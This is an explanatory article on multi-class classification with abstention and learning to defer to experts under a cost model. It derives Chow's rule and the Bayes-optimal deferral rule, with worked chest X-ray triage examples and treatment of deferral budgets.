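# Multi-class classification with abstention or deferral under a cost model: the optimal rule and why it is hard to optimise directly

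## What does it mean for a classifier to abstain or defer at a price?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as marking an email as "spam" or "not spam", or matching a scanned character to a letter of the alphabet. An ordinary classifier names a class for every input, even when its answer is little better than a guess. Classification with abstention lets the classifier decline to answer at a fixed cost. Classification with deferral, which most of the literature calls learning to defer, lets the system pass a difficult input to an expert, either a person or another model that is usually larger and more expensive. The system then bears the cost of consulting the expert and of any mistake the expert makes.

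Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, noted that neural networks could outperform radiologists at detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, but that many obstacles to full automation remained. They suggested triage as an intermediate step, in which the program reads some of the X-rays and radiologists read the rest.

Suppose such a program sorts films into normal, pneumonia and other disease. For each film, it can name one of these classes, pass the film to the radiologist on duty, or refer it to a chest specialist. As invented figures, let a misread film cost the hospital 1, the radiologist's time 0.05 per film, and the specialist's 0.2.

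### Inputs, experts and costs

The input x is the film, and its true class y is one of K classes numbered 1 to K. Each pair (x, y) comes from a fixed probability distribution that nobody knows exactly. The class posterior η_k(x) is the probability that the true class is k, given the input x. For a hazy film, the posteriors might be 0.70 for normal, 0.20 for pneumonia and 0.10 for other disease. These numbers describe the population of patients, and a trained classifier can only estimate them, perhaps badly.

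The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected loss, or risk, is the average loss over the distribution, so an ordinary classifier's risk under the zero-one loss is its error rate.

There are J experts (two in the hospital). Expert j gives the answer m_j, and the expert accuracy a_j(x) is the probability that this answer is correct, given x. Accuracy depends on the input, so a radiologist may read ordinary pneumonia almost perfectly and do much worse on a rare disease. The expert may also know things that x does not contain, such as the patient's history, and a_j(x) then averages over that extra knowledge. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2022) points out that an expert can therefore sometimes outperform even the best possible classifier built on x alone. Training changes the program but not the experts.

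Consulting expert j costs a fee β_j, in units where one classification error costs 1. The deferral cost puts the fee and the expert's possible mistake together:

c_j(x, y) = 1{m_j ≠ y} + β_j

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. A correct reading by the specialist costs 0.2 and a wrong one 1.2. Averaged over the answers the expert might give on x, the cost comes to 1 − a_j(x) + β_j.

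Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, multiply the error term by a weight α_j, so that one expert's mistakes can count for more than another's, and their analysis allows any bounded cost that depends on the input and the true class. They also require each cost to lie between 0 and 1, which the specialist's cost of 1.2 violates. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) treats this bound as harmless because costs can be normalised to meet it, but that is true only if the cost of the program's own errors is divided by the same factor. Dividing the specialist's costs alone by 1.2 would turn 1.2 into 1 and the fee of 0.2 into about 0.17. This would understate the cost of deferring relative to the program's errors, so the hospital could send the specialist films that the program should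 classify.

### The deferral loss

Let d(x) be the decision of the whole system on input x, coded as a number from 1 to K + J. The numbers 1 to K mean "answer with this class", and K + j means "defer to expert j". The deferral loss is

L_def(d, x, y) = 1{d(x) ≤ K} · 1{d(x) ≠ y} + Σ_j c_j(x, y) · 1{d(x) = K + j}

with the sum running over the J experts. Exactly one part of this expression is active for any input. If the system answers, it pays the zero-one loss; if it defers, it pays the deferral cost of the expert it chose and nothing else.

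Suppose that, out of 1,000 films, the system answers 800 itself and gets 40 wrong, sends 150 to the radiologist, who misreads 10, and sends 50 to the specialist, who misreads 1. The system's own errors cost 40, the radiologist costs 10 + 150 × 0.05 = 17.5, and the specialist costs 1 + 50 × 0.2 = 11. The total is 68.5, so the risk is 0.0685 per film. The system's coverage, the share of inputs it answers itself, is 80%. Moving another 100 films from the system to the specialist would add 20 in fees, so it would lower the risk only if it prevented more than 20 errors.

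The formula lets the system consult at most one expert per input. Verma and colleagues consider this sensible when each consultation has its own fee. They point out that when consulting only adds a short delay, the system could just as well message several experts at once, and they propose a separate method for choosing the group.

Abstention is what remains when the deferral cost stops depending on the case. Take a single expert and set c_1(x, y) = c:

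L_abs(d, x, y) = 1{d(x) ≤ K} · 1{d(x) ≠ y} + c · 1{d(x) = K + 1}

The label K + 1 now means "no answer", and its price c is the abstention cost. If several experts all cost c, their labels are interchangeable and can be merged into one. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, likewise describes abstention as deferral with one expert and a constant cost. The expert can be a real person. A radiologist who is right on 90% of films of every kind and charges a fee of 0.05 has an average cost of 0.15 on each kind, so in expectation the system loses nothing by treating deferral to her as abstention at a cost of 0.15.

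The price matters only within a certain range. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri observe in *Learning with Rejection* that, with two classes, a price of 1/2 or more gives no reason to abstain, because a coin flip has an expected loss of only 1/2, and that at a price of zero it is best to abstain on everything. With K classes, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of 1 − 1/K, which is two thirds for the X-ray program.

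In practice, the price represents the cost of whatever happens after the system declines to answer, such as another laboratory test in medicine or a transfer to a human operator in a bank's telephone system. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) note in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* that such a transfer costs far less than cancelling a customer's credit card by mistake.

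A constant price is a poor description, though, when the person downstream is good at some cases and bad at others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a program that detects melanoma but is unreliable on the non-pigmented kind. Under a constant price, the program should pass such cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the program should answer despite its uncertainty. Where the doctor is excellent, the program should defer more readily than its own uncertainty would warrant. Madras and colleagues add that if the doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased program should defer less often on that group.

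### Two ways to represent the system

The decision d(x) has to come out of some trainable model, and researchers build it in two ways.

One design uses two functions, a classifier h(x) that outputs a class and a rejector r(x) that outputs an integer from 0 to J. The system answers with h(x) when r(x) = 0 and defers to expert j when r(x) = j. With several experts, engineers often call the rejector a router. The classifier outputs a class for every film, but the system ignores that output when it defers.

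The other design uses a single model, with no separate rejector, to score an augmented label set containing the K classes and one extra label for each of the J experts. The model computes scores g_1(x), …, g_{K+J}(x), and the system predicts the class or defers to the expert with the highest score. Mozannar and Sontag point out that this takes little engineering, since it needs only an existing network, an additional output layer and a different training loss.

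Each design can imitate the other. For abstention, let a rejector produce a real number s(x) and abstain whenever s(x) ≤ 0. Then define the extra score as

g_{K+1}(x) = max_k g_k(x) − s(x)

with the maximum taken over the K classes. If the class scores are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1 and s(x) = −0.3, the extra score is 2.3, it wins, and the system abstains, just as the rejector would have had it do. Going the other way, subtracting the extra score from the highest class score recovers s(x).

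*Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) shows with a small geometric example that the translation can fail for linear models. Inputs are spread evenly over a disc, which a straight line cuts in two. On one side, the two classes are equally likely at every point, so the system should abstain there at any price below 1/2. On the other side, a second straight line separates the classes perfectly. A linear classifier with a linear rejector reproduces this exactly, using one line for each job. Three linear scores cannot, because such a model abstains where the third score exceeds both of the others. That region is a wedge whose corner sits on the line between the two classes, while the correct region has a single straight edge. The mismatch comes from the maximum in the formula above, since the maximum of several linear functions is generally not linear.

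So the choice of design matters when the model can represent only a limited family of functions, called the hypothesis set H. If any function is allowed, the two designs can express the same decisions. A large neural network falls somewhere in between, and the example doesn't show how much accuracy, if any, a network with K + J outputs loses in practice.

### What the training data must contain

Plain abstention at a known cost needs only inputs x_i labelled with their true classes y_i. Deferral also needs the experts' answers, because the cost of sending a case to an expert depends on what the expert would have answered. Verma and colleagues write the training set as N records (x_i, y_i, m_{i,1}, …, m_{i,J}), where m_{i,j} is expert j's answer on input i. The hospital would need a set of films that both the radiologist and the specialist have read, with a diagnosis established by some other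 means. If the recorded diagnosis were the radiologist's reading, her measured accuracy would be 100% by construction, and the system would learn to treat her as always correct.

Records of this sort are expensive, so some experiments have relied partly on synthetic data. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on chest X-rays with simulated expert readers. Madras and colleagues used semi-synthetic data, citing the difficulty of obtaining real decisions. They suggest that the answers could come from many decision-makers, perhaps through crowdsourcing, rather than only from the person who will later receive the deferred cases, arguing that people tend to make similar mistakes. That assumption is weakest when the aim is to tell one expert's strengths from another's, which is where deferral has the most to offer.

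### From rejection to several experts

Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the recognition of noisy printed characters as minimising expected risk, with weights fixed in advance for the consequences of each decision. The optimum machine had one channel per character, a rejection channel and a network that compared them, which amounts to the augmented label set in hardware. Chow also considered minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow (1970) returned to the relation between errors and rejections and to the optimal rejection rule, now known as Chow's rule, which abstains when the largest class posterior falls below a threshold set by the price of abstaining.

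For decades most work followed that pattern of training a classifier and then rejecting the inputs on which its confidence is low. In 2016 Cortes and colleagues argued that this is too restrictive when the classifier comes from a limited family. In their one-dimensional counterexample, the best available classifier splits a line at a point θ, but the inputs worth rejecting are all those below another point η. Rejecting on low confidence removes a band centred on θ, which cannot match that region at any width. They proposed learning the classifier and the rejector together, each from its own family of functions, and developed this approach for two classes.

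Madras and colleagues then replaced the constant price with the loss of a decision-maker, and proved that rejection at a constant price is a special case. If the decision-maker's loss is α on every example, deferring with a fee γ is equivalent to rejecting at the price α + γ. Their setting was again binary. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag extended deferral to K classes, with a single expert and the extra label.

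Researchers began to study deferral to several experts around 2022. That year, Hemmer and colleagues proposed weighting the classifier and the experts as a mixture, and Verma and colleagues formulated the problem as it is here, with a rejector that decides both whether to defer and to whom. Their version counts only mistakes and charges no fees. Mao, Mohri and Zhong added general costs, including fees, in their 2023 work on multiple experts. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) studied one setting in which the classifier and the deferral decision are learned together, and another in which the classifier is already trained and is treated as one of the experts. In both, they treat direct minimisation of the deferral loss as computationally intractable for most hypothesis sets, which is why nearly all the work since Chow has trained on a smoother substitute for that loss.

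## What is the best possible decision for a given input?

The hospital can calculate the deferral loss on a film only once it knows the diagnosis and the expert's answer, but the system has to choose before then, using only x. The Bayes-optimal rule is the decision rule with the lowest expected loss under the true probabilities. To derive it, suppose that the system has the exact class posteriors η_k(x) and expert accuracies a_j(x). Estimating them from data is a separate problem, discussed later.

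### One input at a time

The risk of a decision rule d is an average over inputs, so it splits into two nested averages:

R(d) = E_x [ E[ L_def(d, x, y) | x ] ]

The inner average is over the true class and the experts' answers for a fixed film x, and the outer average is over films. The inner average depends on the rule only through the decision d(x). If d can be any function, the choice for one film does not constrain the choice for another, so minimising each inner average minimises the overall average. This argument fails when the decisions for different films are linked. A linear model cannot change its decision at one point without changing it at others, and under a cap on total deferrals, deferring one film leaves fewer deferrals for the rest.

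Without such ties, each film presents K + J options, each with its own expected cost. Answering with class k costs 1 whenever the true class is a different one, which happens with probability 1 − η_k(x). The average cost of deferring to expert j is the one given earlier, the expert's chance of error plus the fee. So

cost of answering with class k = 1 − η_k(x)

cost of deferring to expert j = 1 − a_j(x) + β_j

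and the best decision is the option with the smallest cost. Both expressions start from 1, so this amounts to finding the largest number among the posteriors η_k(x) and the fee-adjusted accuracies a_j(x) − β_j. The Bayes-optimal rule is therefore:

- if max_k η_k(x) ≥ max_j (a_j(x) − β_j), answer with the likeliest class;
- otherwise, defer to the expert with the largest a_j(x) − β_j.

Mozannar and Sontag gave the rule for a single free expert. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) proves it for several free experts by the argument above, and then adds fees.

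Verma and colleagues allow for random choices in their derivation, but choosing at random cannot lower the expected cost, because the expected cost of a random choice is a weighted average of the K + J costs and so is at least the smallest of them. For the same reason, how ties are broken does not affect the risk. When the best class and the expert are equally good, Mozannar and Sontag defer and Montreuil and colleagues predict.

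The averaging over true classes must come before the choice of expert. Suppose one reader is always right on pneumonia and always wrong on normal films, a second reader is the reverse, and the two diagnoses are equally likely for the film at hand. Each reader is right half the time, so deferring to either costs 0.5 plus the fee. A system could avoid every error by matching the reader to the diagnosis, but it would have to know the diagnosis first. The proof by Verma and colleagues uses a lower bound that takes the lowest-cost expert separately for each true class, and no system can reach that bound in this case. The rule at the end of their proof averages first and is correct.

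### A worked example

Suppose an input has three possible classes with posteriors 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. On this input, expert A has accuracy 0.8 and costs 0.25 to consult, and expert B has accuracy 0.65 and costs 0.05.

| Option | Chance of error | Fee | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with class 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Answer with class 2 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Answer with class 3 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
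| Defer to A | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Defer to B | 0.35 | 0.05 | **0.40** |

The system should defer to B, although A is right more often. On 1,000 inputs like this one, A would make 200 mistakes and charge fees equivalent to another 250, while B would make 350 mistakes and charge fees equivalent to 50. Choosing B therefore adds 150 mistakes but saves fees equivalent to 200. A would be the better choice if its fee were below 0.20.

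The answer depends on how fees compare with the cost of an error. If errors became twice as costly while the experts' fees stayed the same, the fees measured in units of error cost would halve, to 0.125 for A and 0.025 for B. The expected cost would then be 0.325 for A and 0.375 for B, so the system should switch to A. Anyone uneasy about sending a case to the less accurate expert can first check whether they have set the cost of an error too low.

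*When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treats the fee as a margin, so that with a single expert, deferring is optimal only if it raises the chance of a right answer by at least the fee. Each expert in the example meets this condition when considered alone. A has a 0.8 chance of being right and needs 0.75, while B has a 0.65 chance and needs 0.55, so B exceeds its requirement by more.

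Liu and colleagues also point out that when experts are free, a larger pool can never lower the accuracy of the optimal system, because the system chooses from a longer list. With fees, a larger pool can never raise the optimal system's cost, but it can lower its accuracy. If A were the only expert, the system would defer to A and be right 80% of the time, at a cost of 0.45. Adding B to the pool lowers the cost to 0.40 and the accuracy to 65%.

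### Chow's rule as the constant-cost case

Now replace the experts with a flat price c for giving no answer. The best class costs 1 − max_k η_k(x) and abstaining costs c, so abstaining is cheaper when

max_k η_k(x) < 1 − c

This is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option* (Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal, 2015) gives the example of a program that should name an illness only when it is 80% confident and otherwise recommend further tests. The right abstention cost for that program is c = 0.2.

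The derivation also holds when the abstention cost varies with the input. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a cost c(x), so the threshold 1 − c(x) also varies with x. Deferral fits this form if c(x) is the expected cost of the best expert for x, which is the smallest value of 1 − a_j(x) + β_j over the experts j. The general rule is then to defer when the largest posterior is below 1 − c(x). In the worked example, c(x) is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.60, so the rule defers because the largest posterior is 0.5.

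The K posteriors sum to 1, so the largest is at least 1/K, and predicting that class has an expected cost of at most 1 − 1/K. Abstaining is therefore useful only if it costs less than 1 − 1/K.

When the abstention cost is 1/2, the threshold is also 1/2, so the system answers only when some class has a posterior above 1/2. At this cost or lower, at most one class can pass the threshold, because two posteriors above 1/2 would sum to more than 1. The system can therefore check the classes one by one without finding the largest posterior.

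When the abstention cost c is above 1/2, more than one class can have a posterior above the threshold 1 − c. At c = 0.6 the threshold is 0.4, and posteriors of 0.45, 0.42 and 0.13 put two classes over it, so the system also has to compare them. It predicts the first class, even though that prediction is wrong with probability 0.55, because abstaining has a higher cost of 0.6. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the problem is fundamentally harder when c is above 1/2. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) keeps c below 1/2, as does most of the literature.

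With three classes, the whole rule can be drawn on an equilateral triangle in which each point represents a triple of posteriors. A corner stands for certainty about one class, the midpoint of a side for an even split between two classes, and the centre for three equally likely classes. The points where the posterior of class 1 reaches the threshold 1 − c form a smaller triangle at the class 1 corner, with sides c times as long as those of the large triangle. The same holds for the other two classes at their corners.

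Ramaswamy and colleagues drew this map for three prices:

- At c = 1/3, the corner triangles leave a regular hexagon in the middle, where the system abstains. The hexagon covers two thirds of the area.
- At c = 1/2, the corner triangles touch at the midpoints of the sides. The abstention region is the upside-down triangle between them, a quarter of the area.
- At c = 3/5, the abstention region is a small upside-down triangle around the centre, only 4% of the area. Outside it, the regions for different classes border each other directly.

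The abstention region vanishes at c = 2/3. These areas measure possible posteriors, not how many films fall in each region. If most films are easy to read, their points lie near the corners and the system rarely abstains.

### What the system needs to know

The rule does not require exact probabilities. Charoenphakdee and colleagues note that if c = 0.2 and a class has a posterior above 0.8, it makes no difference whether that posterior is 0.88 or 0.96. For two classes, they reduce Chow's rule to checking whether the posterior of the positive class is above c and whether it is above 1 − c. The rule predicts positive if the posterior is above both thresholds, predicts negative if it is above neither, and abstains if it is above only c. With K classes and c below 1/2, it is enough to check, for each of the K classes, whether its posterior is above 1 − c. They wanted to avoid estimating posteriors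 because the estimates can be unreliable when the model is misspecified or highly flexible.

With experts, the threshold is no longer a known constant, and the system has to compare unknown quantities with one another. It only needs to identify the largest. If the experts are free, multiplying all the posteriors and accuracies by the same positive factor does not change the decision, even if the factor varies from film to film. If the experts charge fees, the same scaling can lead to the wrong choice, because a fee of 0.05 is meaningful only relative to accuracies on the true scale.

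The best decision does not depend on how the experts' errors are related, either, because the system consults only one expert per input and only that expert's accuracy enters the cost. One of the synthetic tests by Montreuil and colleagues includes a group of inputs, 15% of the total, where the best class has a posterior of 0.60, a generalist is right with probability 0.60 and a specialist with probability 0.75. Both experts are right 55% of the time, only the specialist 20%, only the generalist 5%, and neither 20%. The specialist is the best choice, and would remain so if the two experts' errors were independent. At least one of them would then be right 90% of the time instead of 80%, but the specialist would still be right 75% of the time. The overlap would matter only if the system could consult both experts on the same input.

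### How an expert can beat the best classifier

No one who sees only x can be right with probability greater than the largest posterior. An expert who sees only the film and answers class k with probability q_k is right with probability Σ_k q_k η_k(x), which is a weighted average of the posteriors and so cannot exceed the largest one. In the worked example the largest posterior is 0.5 and both experts are more accurate than that, so both must know something about the case that x does not contain.

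Mozannar and Sontag allow for this by giving the expert access to a separate source of information. Suppose that patients with this film have one of two equally common kinds of medical history, which is not part of x. The posteriors are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 for the first kind, and 0.10, 0.55 and 0.35 for the second. Given x alone, the posteriors are the averages of these, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An expert who knows the history and always names the most likely class is right with probability (0.90 + 0.55)/2 = 0.725, compared with 0.5 from x alone. Extra information can never lower the best achievable accuracy, since an expert could always ignore it.

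If the expert is a larger model that receives the same input as the classifier, its accuracy cannot exceed max_k η_k(x), so the Bayes-optimal system never defers to it if using it carries any fee. Deferring to such a model makes sense only because the actual classifier falls short of the best possible one. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) makes the same distinction for people, who may have information that x does not encode, use a decision rule that no model in the chosen family can represent, or both. For an actual classifier h, the comparison is between a_j(x) − β_j and η_{h(x)}(x), the probability that h's answer is right. This probability can be low even when max_k η_k(x) is almost 1, for example when a small network misclassifies a clear photograph of a cat.

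*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical test for whether experts have information beyond x. If they have none, their answers are unrelated to the outcomes among cases with the same x, so swapping the answers of two such cases should make no systematic difference to the experts' accuracy. The test pairs cases with nearly identical inputs, repeatedly swaps the experts' answers at random within each pair, and counts how often the shuffled answers fit the outcomes at least as well as the real ones.

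Alur and colleagues applied the test to patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding in the emergency department of a large academic hospital, taking x to be the nine inputs to a standard risk score. Physicians' decisions to admit or discharge contained information about the right decision that those inputs lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the physicians. The result applies only to those nine inputs, and a program with access to the full patient record might find some of the same information.

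Deferral is worthwhile only if the expert is right more often than the classifier on the given input, by at least the fee. An expert who has useful extra information but uses it badly may never meet that condition.

The rule is also optimal only among systems that accept the expert's answer unchanged. For example, a radiologist might separate normal films from diseased ones perfectly but call every diseased film pneumonia. For a film with posteriors of 0.40 for normal, 0.25 for pneumonia and 0.35 for other disease, the best classifier is right 40% of the time and the radiologist 65%. A system that asked her and then changed "pneumonia" to "other disease" would be right 75% of the time. A deferral system cannot do this because it can only give its own answer or pass on hers.

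### The cost of a wrong choice

The regret of a decision at x is its expected cost minus the smallest expected cost available at x. In the worked example, deferring to A has a regret of 0.05, and answering with class 1, 2 or 3 has a regret of 0.10, 0.30 or 0.40 respectively. A system's average regret over all inputs is its excess risk, the difference between its risk and that of the Bayes-optimal rule.

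If every estimated cost is within ε of the true cost, choosing the option with the lowest estimate gives a regret of at most 2ε. The chosen option's true cost may be up to ε above its estimate, and the best option's estimate may be up to ε above its true cost. In the example, the second-best option costs 0.05 more than B, so estimates within 0.02 of the true costs always lead to B. When two options have nearly equal costs, it is easy to choose the wrong one, but doing so adds little regret.

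Montreuil and colleagues also work out the regret that remains when the classifier h is already fixed and the deferral decisions are as good as possible. Write A(x) for the largest expert accuracy at x, less the fee if there is one. The remaining regret is

max{ max_k η_k(x), A(x) } − max{ η_{h(x)}(x), A(x) }

Suppose that the most likely class has a posterior of 0.7, the classifier predicts a class with a posterior of 0.2, and A(x) = 0.6. Without the expert, the regret would be 0.5. With the expert available, the system defers and the regret is 0.1. If A(x) were 0.7 or more, the regret would be zero. A classifier can therefore be poor wherever some expert is accurate and has a low cost, without harming the whole system. For this reason, it can help to train a limited classifier with the experts in mind, so that it concentrates on the inputs they handle badly.

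### Unequal errors and additional options

So far every wrong answer has cost 1, but in a hospital, missing a case of pneumonia is worse than suspecting it needlessly. Let ℓ(k, y) be the cost of answering k when the true class is y. The expected cost of answering k is then Σ_y η_y(x) ℓ(k, y). For deferring to an expert, the rule by Verma and colleagues averages the cost over the true classes and over the answers the expert might give for each of them. This average depends on which mistakes the expert makes, so the expert's accuracy is no longer enough to compute it.

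A simpler version gives each true class y a weight κ_y, the cost of any wrong answer when y is the truth. Montreuil and colleagues show that a common term then cancels, so the best decision is to choose the class or expert with the largest score. Class k has the score κ_k η_k(x). Expert j has the score g_j(x), the expected value of a quantity that equals κ_y when the expert is right on a case of class y and 0 otherwise. With fees, the expert's score becomes g_j(x) − β_j.

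The hazy film from earlier has posteriors of 0.70 for normal, 0.20 for pneumonia and 0.10 for other disease. If a missed pneumonia costs 5 and any other error costs 1, the class scores are 0.70, 1.00 and 0.10. If the program has to answer, it should predict pneumonia, even though the film is probably normal.

Suppose two readers each charge 0.05. The first is right on 95% of normal films, 90% of pneumonias and 60% of other diseases, and the second on 99%, 60% and 95%. On films like this one, the second reader is slightly more accurate, at 90.8% against 90.5%. But the second reader misses more pneumonias, which raises the expected cost to 0.46, against 0.23 for the first, so the system should defer to the first.

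Unequal costs also change the abstention rule. Suppose there are two classes, and missing a disease costs 5, a false alarm costs 1 and giving no answer costs 0.5. If p is the probability of disease, answering "healthy" has an expected cost of 5p and answering "diseased" has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the system should abstain when p lies between 0.1 and 0.5, a range that is not centred on 1/2. With these error costs, abstention can be optimal even when it costs as much as 5/6, compared with the usual limit of 1/2 for two classes. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends Chow's single threshold to general costs of this kind. Chow had assumed that an error costs more than a rejection, and a rejection more than a correct answer.

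The same method works for options beyond classes and experts. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, study systems that choose an expert and can also buy extra information for that expert, such as passages from a document search. Each expert alone is an option, and so is each pairing of an expert with a source of information. The cost of an option is its probability of error plus the fees, and the system chooses before it sees the information. Buying a source for a given expert lowers the total cost when it reduces that expert's probability of error by more than the source's fee.

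In the worked example, suppose the patient's record costs 0.03 and would raise A's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.82 and B's from 0.65 to 0.75. A with the record costs 0.46, up from 0.45 without it. B with the record costs 0.33, down from 0.40, so the system should buy the record and send it to B.

Montreuil and colleagues calculate each option's error probability using one expert without extra information as a reference. Suppose the reference expert is wrong 20% of the time, and another option is wrong 10% of the time when the reference is right and 60% of the time when the reference is wrong. That option's overall error probability is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. The calculation is valid however closely the two experts' errors are related.

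## What changes when deferrals are limited in number rather than priced?

The optimal rule needs a fee for each expert, measured in classification errors, and many organisations cannot specify one. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, note that a price for rejection is hard to set when errors and rejections are measured in different physical units. A hospital may not know how many misread films an hour of a specialist's time is worth, but it probably knows that she can read 40 of every 100 films, or that its error rate must stay below 4%.

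### A limit acts as a price

Take one expert who charges no fee, and let the system defer at most a share b of its inputs. The gain from deferring x is the resulting drop in the probability of error:

G(x) = a(x) − max_k η_k(x)

Err(d) is the error rate of the whole system under rule d, counting the expert's mistakes, and Def(d) is the share of inputs that d defers. The task is to minimise Err(d) while keeping Def(d) ≤ b.

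Lagrange's method replaces the limit with a charge λ ≥ 0 per deferral, called a multiplier, and minimises Err(d) + λ Def(d). This is the risk with a fee of λ, so the best rule, d_λ, defers when G(x) > λ. Suppose that for some λ this rule defers exactly the share b. Any other rule d then satisfies

Err(d) + λ Def(d) ≥ Err(d_λ) + λb

because d_λ minimises the sum. If d also respects the limit, Def(d) is at most b, so Err(d) cannot be below Err(d_λ). The system should therefore rank inputs by gain and defer from the top until it reaches the limit. If the positive gains run out first, λ is 0 and the limit has no effect.

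Suppose there are five equally likely inputs:

| Input | Gain from deferral | Share deferred, from the top | Total drop in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 20% | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 40% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 60% | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 80% | 0.16 |
| 5 | −0.10 | 100% | 0.14 |

With a limit of 40%, the system defers inputs 1 and 2, as it would at any price between 0.10 and 0.25. Those two numbers also measure the value of the expert's time. For every 1,000 films, time to read 200 more would prevent 20 errors, or 0.10 per film, and losing time for 200 would add 50 errors, or 0.25 per film.

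As with a fee, the program's uncertainty alone does not determine which films to defer. A film that the program gets right with probability 0.70 and the expert with 0.95 takes priority over one where the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.55, because the gain from deferring is 0.25 rather than 0.05. Under plain abstention every rejected input has the same cost, so ranking by gain means first rejecting the inputs whose largest posterior is lowest.

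A price and a limit lead to the same deferrals only for a given mix of inputs. Suppose that in winter the gain on input 3 rises to 0.20. A system with a fixed price of 0.15 would then send 60% of films to the specialist. A system with a fixed limit of 40% would keep her workload constant but leave the errors on input 3 uncorrected.

If several experts have separate limits, each gets its own multiplier λ_j, which adds to any fee β_j. The system compares the largest posterior with the largest a_j(x) − β_j − λ_j.

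### When the limit splits an input

If the limit in the example rises to 50%, deferring inputs 1 and 2 uses up 40%, and only half of input 3 fits into the rest. The best rule always defers inputs 1 and 2 and defers input 3 with probability 1/2, which lowers the error rate by 0.14. A rule without randomness can lower it by at most 0.13. The matching price is exactly 0.10, at which deferring input 3 and answering it have the same expected cost.

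Randomness matters here because a single input has a fifth of the probability. This can happen when x takes only a few values, as on a triage form with a few tick boxes. When x varies continuously, a deterministic rule can split a group of tied inputs as finely as needed.

When single inputs can have large probabilities, finding the best deterministic deferral rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Charusaie and Samadi (2024) prove this in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* using the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. Suppose at most 40% of cases can be deferred, and three inputs have probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. Deferring them reduces their error probabilities by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, and deferring any other input gains nothing. Deferring the first input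 lowers the overall error rate by 0.15 and leaves no room for either of the others. Deferring the other two lowers it by 0.16. A randomised rule that always defers the first input and defers the second half of the time lowers it by 0.19. The difficulty comes from the large probabilities of single inputs, so it would remain even if the model could represent any function.

Avoiding randomness loses little when no single input is common, because deferring inputs in ranked order and stopping at the first that would exceed the limit gives up at most that input's contribution. Charusaie and Samadi also give a fast method for choosing near-optimal deferrals on a training set, but they warn against reducing the training records to "defer" and "don't defer" labels and learning from the labels alone.

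The following invented case shows why. Suppose a film is labelled "defer" only if the expert is right and the program is wrong, and 40% of films of some type get this label. If the program alone is right on the other 60%, it is right more often than the expert, 60% against 40%, and should answer. If both are right on the other 60%, the labels are the same, but the expert is always right and the system should defer.

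### The error-reject curve

For abstention, Chow (1970) derived how the error rate changes as the threshold moves, in a paper that Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. Let Rej(c) be the share of inputs that Chow's rule rejects at price c, and Err(c) the share that it answers wrongly. Now lower the price slightly. The inputs that the system newly rejects are those whose largest posterior is just above 1 − c, so each would have been wrong with a probability of about c. If they make up a share dRej of all inputs, the error rate falls by c · dRej:

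dErr = −c · dRej

At a price of zero the system answers only when it is certain, so it makes no errors. Adding up the changes from there gives

Err(c) = −∫₀ᶜ s dRej(s)

On a graph of the error rate against the rejection rate, the slope at each point is therefore −c. The curve is steepest at the start and flattens as rejections increase. Suppose that out of 1,000 films, the best answer has a 45% chance of being wrong on 40 films, 20% on 60 films and 2% on 900. With no rejections, the expected number of errors is 48. Rejecting the 40 hardest films removes 18 of these errors, and rejecting the next 60 films removes 12. Removing the remaining 18 errors would take 900 more rejections.

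Integrating by parts gives the lowest possible risk at price c:

Err(c) + c · Rej(c) = ∫₀ᶜ Rej(s) ds

At c = 0.3, the system rejects the 40 hardest films and makes an expected 30 errors on the rest, so the risk is 0.030 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.042. The area under the rejection-rate curve from c = 0 to c = 0.3 is also 0.042.

Chow pointed out that these formulas give the error rate from the rejections alone, which can be counted without anyone knowing the right answers. But the formulas assume exact posteriors. If the program reports a 2% chance of error on the 900 easy films and the truth is 5%, the formulas predict 18 errors there instead of 45. Chow suggested comparing the predicted curve with a measured one to test the assumed probabilities.

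The rejection rate Rej(c) is also at most the error rate without rejections divided by c, because every film that the rule rejects has a chance of error above c. In the example, this bound is 0.048/0.3 = 16%, and the actual rate is 4%. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) proves the bound for two classes.

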